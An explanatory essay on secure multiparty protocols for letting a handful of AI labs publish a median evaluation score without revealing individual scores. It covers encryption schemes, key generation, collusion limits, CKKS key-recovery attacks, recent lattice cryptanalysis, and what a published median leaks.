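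Combining the labs' inputs would be easy. Each lab could encrypt a list with its own score in its own slot and zeros everywhere else, and the server would add the five lists. Handling the key would be harder. The labs would have to generate and use it jointly, and make sure that the decrypted CKKS result did not leak information about the key. The published times include none of this work.

Other protocols are designed for data with several owners. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* is the closest fit because it is meant to let rival companies compare business figures such as cash flow or staff turnover. The companies connect to a central server, which does much of the computation but contributes no data and does not learn the result.

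### Four protocols for rival companies

*Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* describes four variants. All of them rank the values by comparing every pair, but they divide the work differently:

| Variant | Who compares the values | Number of clients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits | The server evaluates a scrambled circuit for each pair of clients | 100 | 197 seconds |
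| Additive HE, server compares | The server, on encrypted digits | 100 (two needed to decrypt) | 1,749 seconds |
| Additive HE, clients compare | Pairs of clients, through the server | 100 (all needed to decrypt) | 441 seconds |
| Somewhat homomorphic encryption | The server, with no help until decryption | 25 | Under an hour |

Additive homomorphic encryption allows adding encrypted numbers but not multiplying them together. Somewhat homomorphic encryption allows both, up to a limit. The last variant also used 16-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit numbers used by the others, and ran on a laptop.

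Unlike CKKS, these protocols compare numbers exactly, because they work on binary digits. The variant in which the server compares does this with additive HE, using two lists. If the numbers are 6 and 5, which are 110 and 101 in binary, the first list contains every opening stretch of 6's digits that ends in a 1, which gives 1 and 11. The second contains every opening stretch of 5's digits that ends in a 0, with that 0 changed to a 1, which gives 11. The first number is larger exactly when the two lists share an entry, as they do here. The server can check for a match by subtracting encrypted entries of the same length and multiplying each difference by a random number. The result decrypts to 0 if the entries match and to a meaningless number otherwise.

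This variant is slow because the clients have to decrypt the results of all the comparisons together. When the clients do the comparing, the server can add up the encrypted results itself. For each score it then computes (rank − 3) × a random number + the score. C has rank 3, so the first term is zero and the result is its score, 520. For the other labs, the result is a random-looking number, almost always too long to be a score. The server shuffles these results, and the clients then only have to decrypt one number per lab.

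The garbled-circuit variant is the fastest, but it fails if any client drops out, and it exposes every input if the server colludes with a client. The variant in which clients do the comparisons takes about twice as long and can avoid that weakness. Its time rose only from 336 seconds when two clients had to help with decryption to 441 seconds when all 100 did. Each client sent about 0.3 MB of data. All four variants assume semi-honest parties, and the times exclude the initial distribution of keys.

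A hundred clients make 4,950 pairs, while five labs make 10. If the time fell in proportion to the number of pairs, the 441 seconds would shrink to about one second, plus some waiting for messages. Ten labs, with 45 pairs, would need about four seconds. The actual times may be even shorter, because all 100 clients in the test shared two computers, whereas each lab would have its own.

### Protocols for much larger groups

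In *Piquant ε*, Keller, Imola and colleagues (2025) estimated five quantiles of a million records in under a minute. (A quantile is the value at a given relative position in sorted data, so the median is the 0.5 quantile.) Each record could take any of a billion values, and the protocol assumes that each record belongs to a different client.

Clients split their values into secret shares, send one share to each of two servers and can then go offline. One server might belong to the organisation that wants the statistic and the other to an independent body. The system protects the clients as long as one server is honest, even if the other server and any number of clients are malicious. To catch tampering, the servers also hold shares of each value multiplied by a number hidden from both servers. A server that altered its share of the value would have to guess the matching change to its share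 of the product, though it could still halt the computation.

To avoid sorting all million values, the servers first use a small random sample to estimate a range around each quantile, then work only on the values inside it. They add random noise for differential privacy to everything they reveal, including these estimates.

That noise makes the method unsuitable for a small group of labs. The final step uses a slice of the sorted data on both sides of the wanted rank. For one median on a scale of 1,024 possible scores, with a typical privacy setting (ε = 1) and a 5% allowance for error, the formula of Keller and colleagues requires about 119 values on each side, but five labs have only two. The experiment is still useful to them because it suggests that protection against a malicious server need not make a small computation slow.

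*SafeStats* offers even faster medians if both computing parties are semi-honest. The parties hold the data in secret shares, so the labs could again split their scores between two servers. In a test on attendance figures for about 1,195 students, the median took 0.04 seconds on a simulated local network and 1.45 seconds on a simulated long-distance connection, where each message and its reply took 50 milliseconds. The parties exchanged about 2.7 MB. A standard method that shuffled and compared the values took 0.76 seconds on the local network and 9.9 seconds on the long-distance connection.

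SafeStats gains this speed by counting instead of comparing. The attendance figures had only 100 possible values, so the parties could turn each record into a hidden row of 100 digits, with a single 1 marking its value. Adding up the rows gives a hidden count of the students with each value. This works best for long lists with few possible values. Ordinary comparisons would be better for a short list with many possible values, such as five scores on a scale of 1,024.

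### What this means for three to ten labs

The labs would have no reason to choose a protocol for its speed, because they would publish a median a few times a year at most. Even the slowest star-network variant would be fast enough. It compared 300 pairs in under an hour, or less than 12 seconds per pair. At that rate, comparing all ten pairs among five labs would take less than two minutes.

The labs would therefore have time to use exact comparisons instead of CKKS. CKKS lets the server do everything alone except decryption, but it introduces rounding errors and requires a minimum gap between scores. The somewhat homomorphic variant also lets the server work alone until decryption, and its results are exact. The labs would also have time to add protection against malicious parties, which neither the CKKS experiments nor the star-network protocols provide.

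All of this takes little computing time because the labs would run the evaluation without encryption, on their own computers, and only the final score would enter the protocol. Running the whole evaluation under encryption, so that an outside tester could examine a model without seeing its inner workings, would take far more.

One small part of that job is choosing the next token. A language model writes one token at a time, often taking the one with the highest score. Mazzone and colleagues measured 12.83 seconds for a choice of this kind among 128 options. At that speed, if a model wrote a million tokens during an evaluation, these choices alone would take almost five months. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and before each choice they perform billions of multiplications, which would also have to run under encryption.

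## Where trusted setup and limits on collusion fail

A median protocol hides the labs' scores only if certain people behave as expected, some of them before the computation starts. What the labs must rely on depends on the protocol, but the possibilities are these:

| What the labs rely on | When it matters | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever generates the decryption key keeps no copy | Before the run | That party can decrypt any encrypted score it gets hold of |
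| Each public key belongs to the lab named on it | Before the run | An impostor can read messages meant for that lab |
| Nobody has rigged the shared random values | Before the run | The person who rigged them may be able to recover keys or forge proofs |
| The servers keep their data apart | During the run and afterwards | Together they can reconstruct the scores |
| Only a limited number of labs conspire | During the run and afterwards | The conspirators can read the other labs' scores |

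Labs can collude after the computation has ended by pooling their old records. Two labs that followed the protocol in 2026 could do this in 2029, after one had bought the other.

### A third party that sets up the keys and leaves

*Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* assumes that a trusted third party handles the setup. It suggests using a certificate authority, a body that vouches for who owns a public key. The third party either certifies the clients' keys or generates the keys for threshold decryption. After that, it must stay out of the main protocol and not collude with anyone, including the server.

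The labs need to trust a party that certifies their keys much less than one that generates them. If a certifier vouched for a false key, the labs could find out by meeting and reading each other their keys' fingerprints (short codes computed from the keys), which is easy for five companies. A party that generated the keys could keep a copy of the decryption key, and the labs would have no way to detect this through the protocol.

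AI labs have no obvious good choice of key generator. METR already handles developers' confidential information, but it needs their cooperation for its other work. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a government, which might want the scores for itself. An accounting firm would know how to keep secrets, but would probably want the labs as clients. If the labs did find someone they all trusted completely, they could send that person their unencrypted scores. Using a key generator is a little safer, because it couldn't read the scores without also getting the encrypted versions from the server. But the labs would still have to trust the key generator and the server never to cooperate.

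### Making a key that nobody holds

The labs can avoid the problem by using *distributed key generation*, in which they create a key together and nobody ever holds all of it. Torben Pedersen described a widely used method in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991).

Suppose three labs work with powers of 5 modulo 23. Each lab secretly chooses an exponent, in this case 3, 4 and 6, and they announce 5³, 5⁴ and 5⁶, which leave remainders of 10, 4 and 8. Anyone can multiply these to get the joint public key: 10 × 4 × 8 = 320, which leaves 21. The matching private key is 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, because 5¹³ also leaves 21, but no lab adds up the exponents. To decrypt a message, each lab applies its own exponent and the labs combine the results. To let a smaller group decrypt, each lab also splits its exponent into shares for the others. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the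 exponent 3 from 10, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method for ordinary computers can do it in a reasonable time.

The last lab to announce its number can still take control of the joint key. Suppose the third lab waits until the others have announced 10 and 4, whose product leaves 17, and then announces 15 instead of 8. The joint key becomes 17 × 15 = 255, which leaves 2, as does 5². The third lab therefore knows the whole private key and can decrypt everything alone. To prevent this, each lab can commit to its number before seeing the others', or prove that it knows the exponent behind its number without revealing it. The cheating lab could not give that proof, because the exponent behind 15 depends on the other labs' secrets.

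Distributed key generation removes the need for a trusted dealer, but the labs still need to verify each other's identities, ensure that everyone receives the same announcements, and limit how many of them collude.

Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues describe a similar procedure for CKKS in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (2021). Each lab combines its own secret with the same public list of random numbers. A lab that chose this list alone might build in a hidden pattern that exposed the others' secrets. The labs can instead agree on a phrase and compute the list from it with a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably.

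In Blass and Kerschbaum's protocol, each party encrypts under a key it chooses, rather than a joint key, and proves that it has followed the rules. But the protocol uses Groth–Sahai proofs, which need shared values that someone must generate honestly, so it still requires a trusted setup.

### How many labs can conspire

*Honest-majority* protocols assume that fewer than half of the parties collude. Many of them use a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To hide its score from any single party, a lab draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the score, and gives each party the line's height at a different point. One party's point reveals nothing about the score, but any two parties can combine their points to recover the line and read the score from it.

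The parties can add two hidden scores by adding the heights they hold, since the sum of two lines is also a line. If they multiply the heights instead, the results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Three labs can therefore do any calculation while protecting their scores from any one lab that snoops. To protect against two, they must start with parabolas, whose products take five points to determine, so a fourth lab adds no protection but a fifth raises the limit to two.

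*Dishonest-majority* protocols protect a lab even if all the others conspire against it. They need more computation, mostly public-key cryptography to prepare random values, but the extra computation is small when there are only a few scores.

| Labs | Honest majority: conspirators it withstands | Honest majority: labs that can quit | Dishonest majority: conspirators it withstands | Dishonest majority: labs that can quit |
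|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Protecting against more conspirators means tolerating fewer dropouts. If the other labs can finish without lab E, they hold enough information between them to read E's score. If they can't read it, E can stop the run by dropping out. The threshold schemes in *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* let the labs choose how many of them are needed to decrypt. With five labs, a scheme that needs any three withstands two conspirators and two dropouts, while one that needs all five withstands four conspirators but no dropouts.

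Other designs put all the trust in two servers. *Efficient Two-Party Secure Aggregation via Incremental Distributed Point Function*, by Cheng, Mitrokotsa and colleagues, finds the k-th ranked value from inputs that any number of clients split between two servers. The servers must follow the rules and must not combine their halves. They also need matching random values before the run starts, and a dealer who supplied these and kept a copy could help one server unmask the other's data. A company that sold such a service would also have to share the proceeds with an almost equal partner, as *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* points out.

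### Shareholdings and shared clouds

It is hard to say how many independent parties there are among the AI developers, because they own parts of each other and rent each other's computers. At the end of 2025, three companies that develop their own models had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | Investments | Cloud and chip contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic | OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion, Anthropic $30 billion |
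| Google | About 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents from early 2025 | Up to a million AI chips for Anthropic; some cloud capacity for OpenAI |
| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic | A main cloud provider for Anthropic; a $38 billion contract with OpenAI |

Later funding rounds have probably changed the percentages.

A shareholding changes the incentive to share information and makes a promise not to collude harder to believe. It does not give the shareholder access to the lab's protocol messages, and according to the same court documents, Google had no voting rights or board seats at Anthropic.

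Cloud contracts are a more direct problem, because the owner of a computer can usually read its memory. (Secure enclaves are meant to prevent this, but then the labs have to trust the chip maker.) Suppose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run an honest-majority protocol that withstands one dishonest party, and Anthropic runs its part on Google's cloud. A dishonest administrator at Google might then be able to read both Google's and Anthropic's data, which is enough to reconstruct OpenAI's score. A dishonest-majority protocol would protect OpenAI but not Anthropic, because Anthropic's score would still be on Google's machine.

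Each lab can avoid this problem by running its part of the computation on a machine it owns, since the work is small enough for an ordinary office computer. If the labs also use a dishonest-majority protocol, the others can't learn a lab's score from the protocol's messages even if they all collude, so it no longer matters much who owns shares in whom. With four to six companies that have this many ties, I expect few lawyers would accept anything weaker.

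### Leaving with the answer

A lab that can stop the run may also be able to see the result first. When the three firms added their numbers, R could have worked out the total from P's and Q's announcements and then withheld its own, leaving P and Q without the total.

Richard Cleve showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* (1986) that no protocol can rule this out in general. Suppose two parties want to flip a coin by exchanging r messages. After each message, each party needs a fallback result in case the other quits. The probability that the two fallbacks agree starts at 1/2, because they are independent, and must reach 1 by the end, so at least one message must raise it by at least 1/(2r). Around that message, one party's fallback is better informed than the other's, and that party can bias the coin by quitting at the right moment. The bias gets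 smaller as r grows but never reaches zero.

If parties could compute every function fairly, they could also flip a fair coin, by each entering a random 0 or 1 and computing whether the two match. Two parties can't do this, nor can a larger group in which half or more may conspire, so no method lets them compute every function fairly. Some functions can still be computed fairly. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues showed in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (2008) that two parties can fairly find out who has the larger number, if the range of possible numbers is small.

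The binary search for the median limits the damage because it reveals the answer gradually. If E quits as soon as it sees the result of a round, it is only one round ahead of the others. In the earlier example, E could learn in round 7 that the median was 520, while the other labs knew only that it was between 513 and 527.

For a published statistic, a better solution is to let an outsider receive the result. The labs rank their scores in encrypted form and send their pieces of the decrypted median to a regulator, who combines and publishes them. E can still refuse to send its piece, but it has to decide before it knows whether the median is embarrassing. The regulator receives only pieces of the median, so it cannot read the scores. It could tip off a favoured lab before publication, but a few hours' notice of a public number would give that lab little advantage. This solution does not work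 with the binary search, because every lab sees each "higher" and "lower".

Another option is to penalize a party that quits early. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014), Bentov and Kumaresan have each party pay a deposit, which it loses to the others if it takes the result without passing it on. The labs could write the same rule into an ordinary contract if the protocol can show who quit. The deposit would have to be worth more to a lab than suppressing the figure, which could mean a very large deposit for a company with billions in revenue.

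### How a CKKS result can reveal the key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio, 2021) shows that someone who sees a decrypted CKKS result and the ciphertext it came from may be able to work out the secret key while following the protocol.

For example, suppose the scheme used single numbers modulo 97 and the secret key s were 5. To encrypt the message 40, the sender picks a random number a = 23, adds a small error of 2 to the message, and computes b = 40 + 2 − 23 × 5 = −73, which is 24 modulo 97. The ciphertext is the pair (23, 24). The key holder decrypts it by computing b + a × s = 24 + 115 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. CKKS returns 42 and treats the extra 2 as a rounding error.

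But now anyone who has the ciphertext knows that 24 + 23s leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97, so 23s leaves a remainder of 18. The only value of s from 0 to 96 that satisfies this is 5. An exact scheme would avoid this by rounding the result to 40 before showing it. The attacker would then know only that the remainder is 40 plus some unknown error, which fits several keys.

Real CKKS keys have thousands of coefficients, but the attack needs only simple algebra, and Li and Micciancio carried it out against the main CKKS libraries of the time. It would seriously threaten the labs, because when they decrypt a median jointly, the lab that combines the pieces sees the full result with its errors, such as 520.0013 rather than 520. That lab could use the errors to recover the key and decrypt all five scores.

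The usual remedy is to add random noise to the result before anyone sees it, enough to hide the original error. In joint decryption, each lab must add noise to its own piece of the decryption, because the piece would otherwise expose that lab's share of the key. The noise reduces precision, but the labs need only ten binary digits. The noise must be large enough for the worst possible inputs. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered keys from systems that had set the noise for typical inputs.

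Exact schemes are safer here, but Cheon, Choe and colleagues showed in *Attacks Against the IND-CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (2024) that these schemes can also reveal their keys if their settings allow occasional decryption errors.

### The lattice problem underneath

Finding s from many equations with unknown small errors is called *learning with errors*, or LWE. It is equivalent to a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CKKS relies on a variant called Ring-LWE, which replaces single numbers with polynomials. This makes keys much smaller but gives the lattice an algebraic structure that an attacker might exploit.

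On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. An unreleased Claude model found the algorithm, according to KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026), and three independent researchers confirmed the attack for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected.

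The most careful review so far is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members include Micciancio. It gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the degree of the polynomials and k, the rank, is the number of polynomials in the key. For the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American cryptographic standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it much slower than older attacks. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of these standards to do nothing for now.

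That reassurance carries over only partly to CKKS. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and become more secure by raising the rank, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs. A CKKS key has rank 1 and a degree n that is typically between 8,192 and 65,536, and CKKS users raise the degree when they need more security. The attack's advantage over exponential attacks grows as the degree rises. At a fixed rank, the bits of security against the new attack grow with the square of log n, so doubling the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 would add only about 14%. The same change would roughly double the bits of security against an exponential attack.

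CIRG did not estimate the resources needed to attack CKKS, and the constant factors may well make that attack impractical too. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Cryptographers disagree about how much protection the constants offer. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that constants "very often are improved". In a later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that much depends on whether somebody can reduce the resources needed for higher ranks, a barrier that CKKS doesn't have. According to KIberblick, the cryptographer Chris Peikert sees a different obstacle: the attack expands the lattice to an enormous number of dimensions, and avoiding this would take new ideas.

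Attacks by ordinary computers have also improved in theory. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) presents an algorithm that recovers secret keys in time that grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, and applies it to CKKS. The modulus of a CKKS key is normally a product of many primes, and an attacker can work with just one of them because the secret and the errors stay the same. The algorithm then guesses the secret one coefficient at a time, and detects wrong guesses because they change the length of the error by a measurable amount. For a ring of degree N, it takes about 2^(N / (2 ln ln N)) steps. At N = 32,768 that is roughly 2^7000, ignoring terms that vanish as N grows. Users normally choose CKKS settings so that the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps, so this algorithm is not a practical threat at present.

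Another classical attack builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT write out a version for Ring-LWE with secrets made of 0s and 1s. This attack too would be useful only at astronomical sizes.

LWE without the extra structure has held up better. CIRG says Anthropic found no better quantum attack on it, and that some of the new results strengthen its theoretical basis. In August 2026, Daniel Simon posted a draft that claims a fast quantum algorithm for a problem researchers have linked to LWE in general. If correct, the draft would threaten LWE even without the extra structure, but the news page *Quantum Security & PQC* says several of the main proofs are only sketches.

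These results give most users a reason to watch the standards bodies. AI labs also have to worry that the other participants are among the organisations most likely to find the next attack. Anthropic reports on its *Frontier Red Team* page that its Mythos model took 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic shared its lattice results with cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, but a lab that found a practical attack on CKKS could instead keep it secret and read its rivals' scores.

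The scores would lose much of their value within a few years as newer models replaced the ones tested, so an attack that needs a future quantum computer matters less here than for state secrets. Labs that want to avoid the lattice question can use Shamir's secret sharing, in which a single point on a random line reveals nothing about the secret, however powerful the attacker's computer. They would still need private channels to send the points, and they would again have to trust that fewer than half of the labs conspire.

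## What the published median gives away in a small group

When the five labs publish a median of 520, they publish lab C's exact score, and better cryptography cannot prevent this. Cryptographers call whatever people can infer from an output "acceptable leakage". As *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) points out, this leakage occurs whether the parties use a protocol, a trusted third party or secure hardware.

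Whether the leakage is acceptable depends on what the parties compute. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, note that the usual definitions of security don't limit what the output itself reveals. For example, if two people secretly compute their average salary, each can work out the other's exactly.

### One lab's exact score

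With an odd number of labs, the median is always one lab's own score. A newspaper reader who sees a median of 520 and knows nothing else about the five labs has a one in five chance of guessing whose score it is. But if public benchmarks usually rank C's models third, someone who follows AI can reasonably guess that the score is C's.

Privacy loss can be measured in bits, and a score with 1,024 possible values contains ten. According to *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026), the sum of five numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere in its range, reveals about 0.16 bits about each of them. A similar calculation for the median gives about 1.4 bits, more than eight times as much, because each lab has a one in five chance of its own score being the published median. Each doubling of the number of possible scores adds about 0.2 bits to the median's leakage and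 almost nothing to the sum's.

An eavesdropper could learn more. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (Yu, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who reads every message between the parties, and controls at least one party, can tell who holds the median and who is above or below it. This would reveal that the 520 is C's. The proof assumes that the parties send their messages over unsecured channels and use no MPC, so it does not apply to labs that use a secure protocol over encrypted connections.

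### What each lab can work out

The labs themselves learn more than a newspaper reader, because each knows its own score. Take any one lab and sort the scores of the other four. The second and third of these are the two middle scores, and there are three possibilities:

- If the lab's score is between the two middle scores, two rivals are below it and two are above it, so its own score is the median.
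- If the lab's score is below both, the lower middle score is the median.
- If the lab's score is above both, the upper middle score is the median.

The median is therefore the lab's own score, moved if necessary into the interval between the two middle scores of the others. If the lab scored x and the middle scores are y₂ and y₃, the median is max(y₂, min(x, y₃)). Each lab can use this rule to interpret the 520:

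| Lab | Middle scores of the other four (hidden) | What the lab learns about the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A (412) | 520 and 610 | One scored exactly 520, one scored lower and two scored higher |
| B (455) | 520 and 610 | The same as A |
| C (520) | 455 and 610 | Two scored lower and two scored higher |
| D (610) | 455 and 520 | One scored exactly 520, two scored lower and one scored higher |
| E (733) | 455 and 520 | The same as D |

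(With ties, "lower" and "higher" become "no higher" and "no lower".)

The published median is C's score. The other four labs therefore each learn a rival's exact score, though not which rival it belongs to, while C learns no other lab's exact score.

Each lab also learns roughly where it ranks. A learns that it trails at least three rivals, the nearest by 108 points. E learns that it leads at least three, but can't tell whether the fourth is ahead of it. Knowing that it is behind might tempt A to cut safety work to catch up.

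Two labs that share their scores can narrow things down further:

- A and B are both below the median, so they learn that 520 is the lowest score among C, D and E.
- D and E are both above it, so they learn that 520 is the highest score among A, B and C.
- A and E are on opposite sides, so they learn that one of the other three scored 520, one scored lower and one scored higher.
- C and any partner learn only how many of the other three are on each side of 520.

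If A, B and D secretly share their scores with each other, they know that 520 belongs to either C or E, and that the other of the two scored higher. They could then infer that C scored 520 from any public evidence that E is ahead of C.

### Probing with false scores

A lab that is willing to lie can choose what it learns. Suppose C enters 0 in one run and 1023 in the next, while its rivals enter the same true scores both times:

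| C enters | All five entries in order | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 412, 455, 610, 733 | 455 |
| 1023 | 412, 455, 610, 733, 1023 | 610 |

C has now learned its rivals' two middle scores, 455 and 610. It would have learned neither by entering its true score. A needs only one run with a false score to learn its own rivals' middle scores, because its true score already gives it 520 and entering 1023 would give it 610.

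Two conspiring labs can learn every score in the group in three runs. If A and B both enter 0, the median is the lowest of the other three scores, 520. If one enters 0 and the other 1023, the median is the middle score, 610. If both enter 1023, it is the highest, 733. A and B then only have to work out which of the other labs each score belongs to.

The mean is much harder to probe. Baccarini and colleagues prove that an attacker's own input does not affect what it learns from a sum or an average, because the attacker can always subtract that input. With a median, the attacker's input determines which of the other scores is published.

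Protocols that withstand malicious parties still allow probing, because they accept false inputs. The labs can make probing harder by committing to their scores. Each lab deposits a sealed, encrypted record of its score before the first run, and the protocol checks later entries against it. C could still enter a false 0 once, but it could not switch to 1023 in a rerun. This matters most after a failed run, because a lab could watch the binary search until it knew the median, make the run fail and then ask for another. The labs should therefore allow a rerun only with the same committed scores.

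Limits on the number of runs also help. *Privacy Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a Meta design for experiments on data from two parties. The design checks access rights, enforces rate limits and adds noise before it reveals an output. The labs would have to count every published statistic against such a limit. If they published the second and fourth scores along with the median, perhaps to show the spread, three of the five exact scores would be public after one run.

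### When a lab leaves

Suppose E drops out after the first publication, and the other four labs publish the lower of their two middle scores as the median. The published median falls from 520 to 455, which is B's score, even though B only stayed in the group.

The fall also says something about E. Here is what the four remaining labs would publish after each possible departure:

| Lab that leaves | Remaining scores | New published median |
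|---|---|---|
| A | 455, 520, 610, 733 | 520 |
| B | 412, 520, 610, 733 | 520 |
| C | 412, 455, 610, 733 | 455 |
| D | 412, 455, 520, 733 | 455 |
| E | 412, 455, 520, 610 | 455 |

The median falls only if the departing lab scored 520 or more, so everyone learns that E scored at least that much. C knows that the 520 is its own score, so it also learns that E scored higher.

Publishing the average of the two middle scores can still reveal a score, even though the average itself is usually nobody's score. After E's departure, the average would be 487.5. Anyone who remembers the 520 and guesses that it is one of the two middle scores can double 487.5 and subtract 520 to get the other, 455.

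Publishing the mean before and after a lab leaves exposes that lab's exact score. The five scores add up to 2,730, and without E they add up to 1,997, so E's score is the difference, 733. Baccarini and colleagues show that this happens whenever a group repeats an average without one member and adds nobody new. The median reveals only the rough position of the lab that left, but it exposes another lab's exact score.

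Their advice for repeated averages is to replace about half of the other participants between runs. With six others, a participant then loses only about 30% as much privacy in the second run as in the first. AI labs could hardly follow this advice, because there are no other frontier developers to swap in. After a lab joins or leaves, they could instead wait to publish until most of the remaining labs have new models and new scores.

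Researchers have known about this weakness of medians since the 1970s. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) considers a database that gives only the median of exactly k entries, where k is odd and all entries are different. The attacker starts with k + 1 entries and asks for the median with each one left out in turn. This produces only two different answers, which show whether each entry is in the upper or the lower half. With one more entry to compare against, the attacker can find an exact value and its owner. The attack takes at most 3(k + 1)/2 + 2 questions.

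For groups of five, that is 11 medians drawn from seven labs. A minimum of five contributors, which competition lawyers often ask for, therefore doesn't protect labs that publish medians for many overlapping groups. *Privacy Vulnerabilities of Dataset Anonymization Techniques* (2019) likewise studies attacks that use minimum, maximum and median queries on a system that rejects queries about small groups. Nobody would plan to publish 11 overlapping medians, but publishing separate figures for American labs, labs with open models and all labs together would be a step in that direction.

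### Scores that are already public

Developers publish some evaluation results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Each public score has the same effect as a conspirator who shares its score with the whole world:

| Labs whose scores are public | What anyone can infer from the 520 |
|---|---|
| A | One of the other four scored exactly 520 |
| A and B | The lowest score among C, D and E is 520 |
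| A, B and D | The lower of C's and E's scores is 520 |
| A, B, D and E | C scored 520 |

A system card can also help a reader identify the lab in the middle, even if it doesn't give a score on the same test. The reader can't treat a score on one test as a score on another, but a rough ranking of the labs may be enough.

The danger lasts as long as the old median remains in newspaper archives. If A, B, D and E each published their own scores a year later, they would also expose C's score without C's agreement. The labs could prevent this by promising not to publish their individual scores, but then a scheme meant to inform the public would give them a reason to disclose less.

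### Adding randomness

Böhler and Kerschbaum address the same problem in *Secure Sublinear Time Differentially Private Median Computation* (2020). The exact median is a value from somebody's data, and an attacker can use medians to uncover particular people's values. Their solution is differential privacy, which uses randomness to ensure that one party's input changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

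Simply adding noise to the median of 520 would not work well. If the scores were 0, 0, 0, 1023 and 1023, changing one of the zeros to 1023 would move the median from 0 to 1023, the full range of the scale. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change one lab could cause, so at ε = 1 it would average about a thousand points.

Böhler and Kerschbaum instead use the *exponential mechanism*, which picks the answer at random from all possible values, with a higher probability for values nearer the middle of the list. For five labs, a natural way to rate a possible answer is to count the scores below it. The ideal count is 2.5, half of the group, so the answer's utility is minus the distance between its count and 2.5. If one lab changes its score, the count changes by at most 1. The mechanism picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(ε × utility / 2).

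With ε = 1, the example looks like this:

| Possible answers | Scores below | Utility | Weight of each answer | Number of answers | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–412 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.29 | 413 | 29.5% |
| 413–455 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 43 | 5.1% |
| 456–520 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.78 | 65 | 12.6% |
| 521–610 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.78 | 90 | 17.5% |
| 611–733 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 123 | 14.5% |
| 734–1023 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.29 | 290 | 20.7% |

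About half the time, the published "median" would be at or below the lowest score in the group or above the highest. It would be within 50 points of 520 only about one time in five. Each extreme answer is less likely than an answer near the middle, but together they are likely because there are 703 of them.

Raising ε to 5 would put the answer between 456 and 610 about nine times in ten. But a change in one lab's score could then make some answers up to 148 times as likely, which is a very weak privacy guarantee.

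Böhler and Kerschbaum define their guarantee a little differently, for adding or removing one record. This gives each answer a weight of e^(ε × utility), and with ε = 1 the share of answers below the lowest score or above the highest falls to 31%. But everyone knows which labs take part, so the guarantee needs to protect their scores. Changing a score amounts to removing one record and adding another, which raises the limit from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 7.4.

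The method works well on the data it was designed for. Böhler and Kerschbaum tested it on 100,000 credit card payments and 175,000 shipment weights, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5. The average error was at most about four units (one unit was one cent in the payments data). In their timing tests, two semi-honest parties held between 1,000 and a million records each, and even the largest runs between Ohio and Frankfurt took less than 7 seconds.

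*Secure Multi-party Computation of Differentially Private Median* (2020), a companion paper by the same researchers, extends the approach to many users. Finding the median for a million users took three minutes. In the abstract, the researchers recommend the protocols even for small numbers of users because the error does not depend on how many there are. That is true of the error measured in positions. At ε = 1, the answer is typically about two positions from the middle, whatever the size of the group. Among 100 labs spread evenly over the scale, two positions would be about 20 points, but among five labs, the value two positions from the middle is the highest or lowest. The formula from Piquant ε also requires far more values than five labs have.

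Other ways of adding noise do not help five labs either. Each lab could add noise to its own score and publish the result, which would remove the need for secure computation. *Privacy by Postprocessing the Discrete Laplace Mechanism* (2026) gives a fast way to estimate a median from such noisy values without bias, meaning that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions. But each lab would still have to add about a thousand points of noise, and the public would see only one estimate rather than an average of many.

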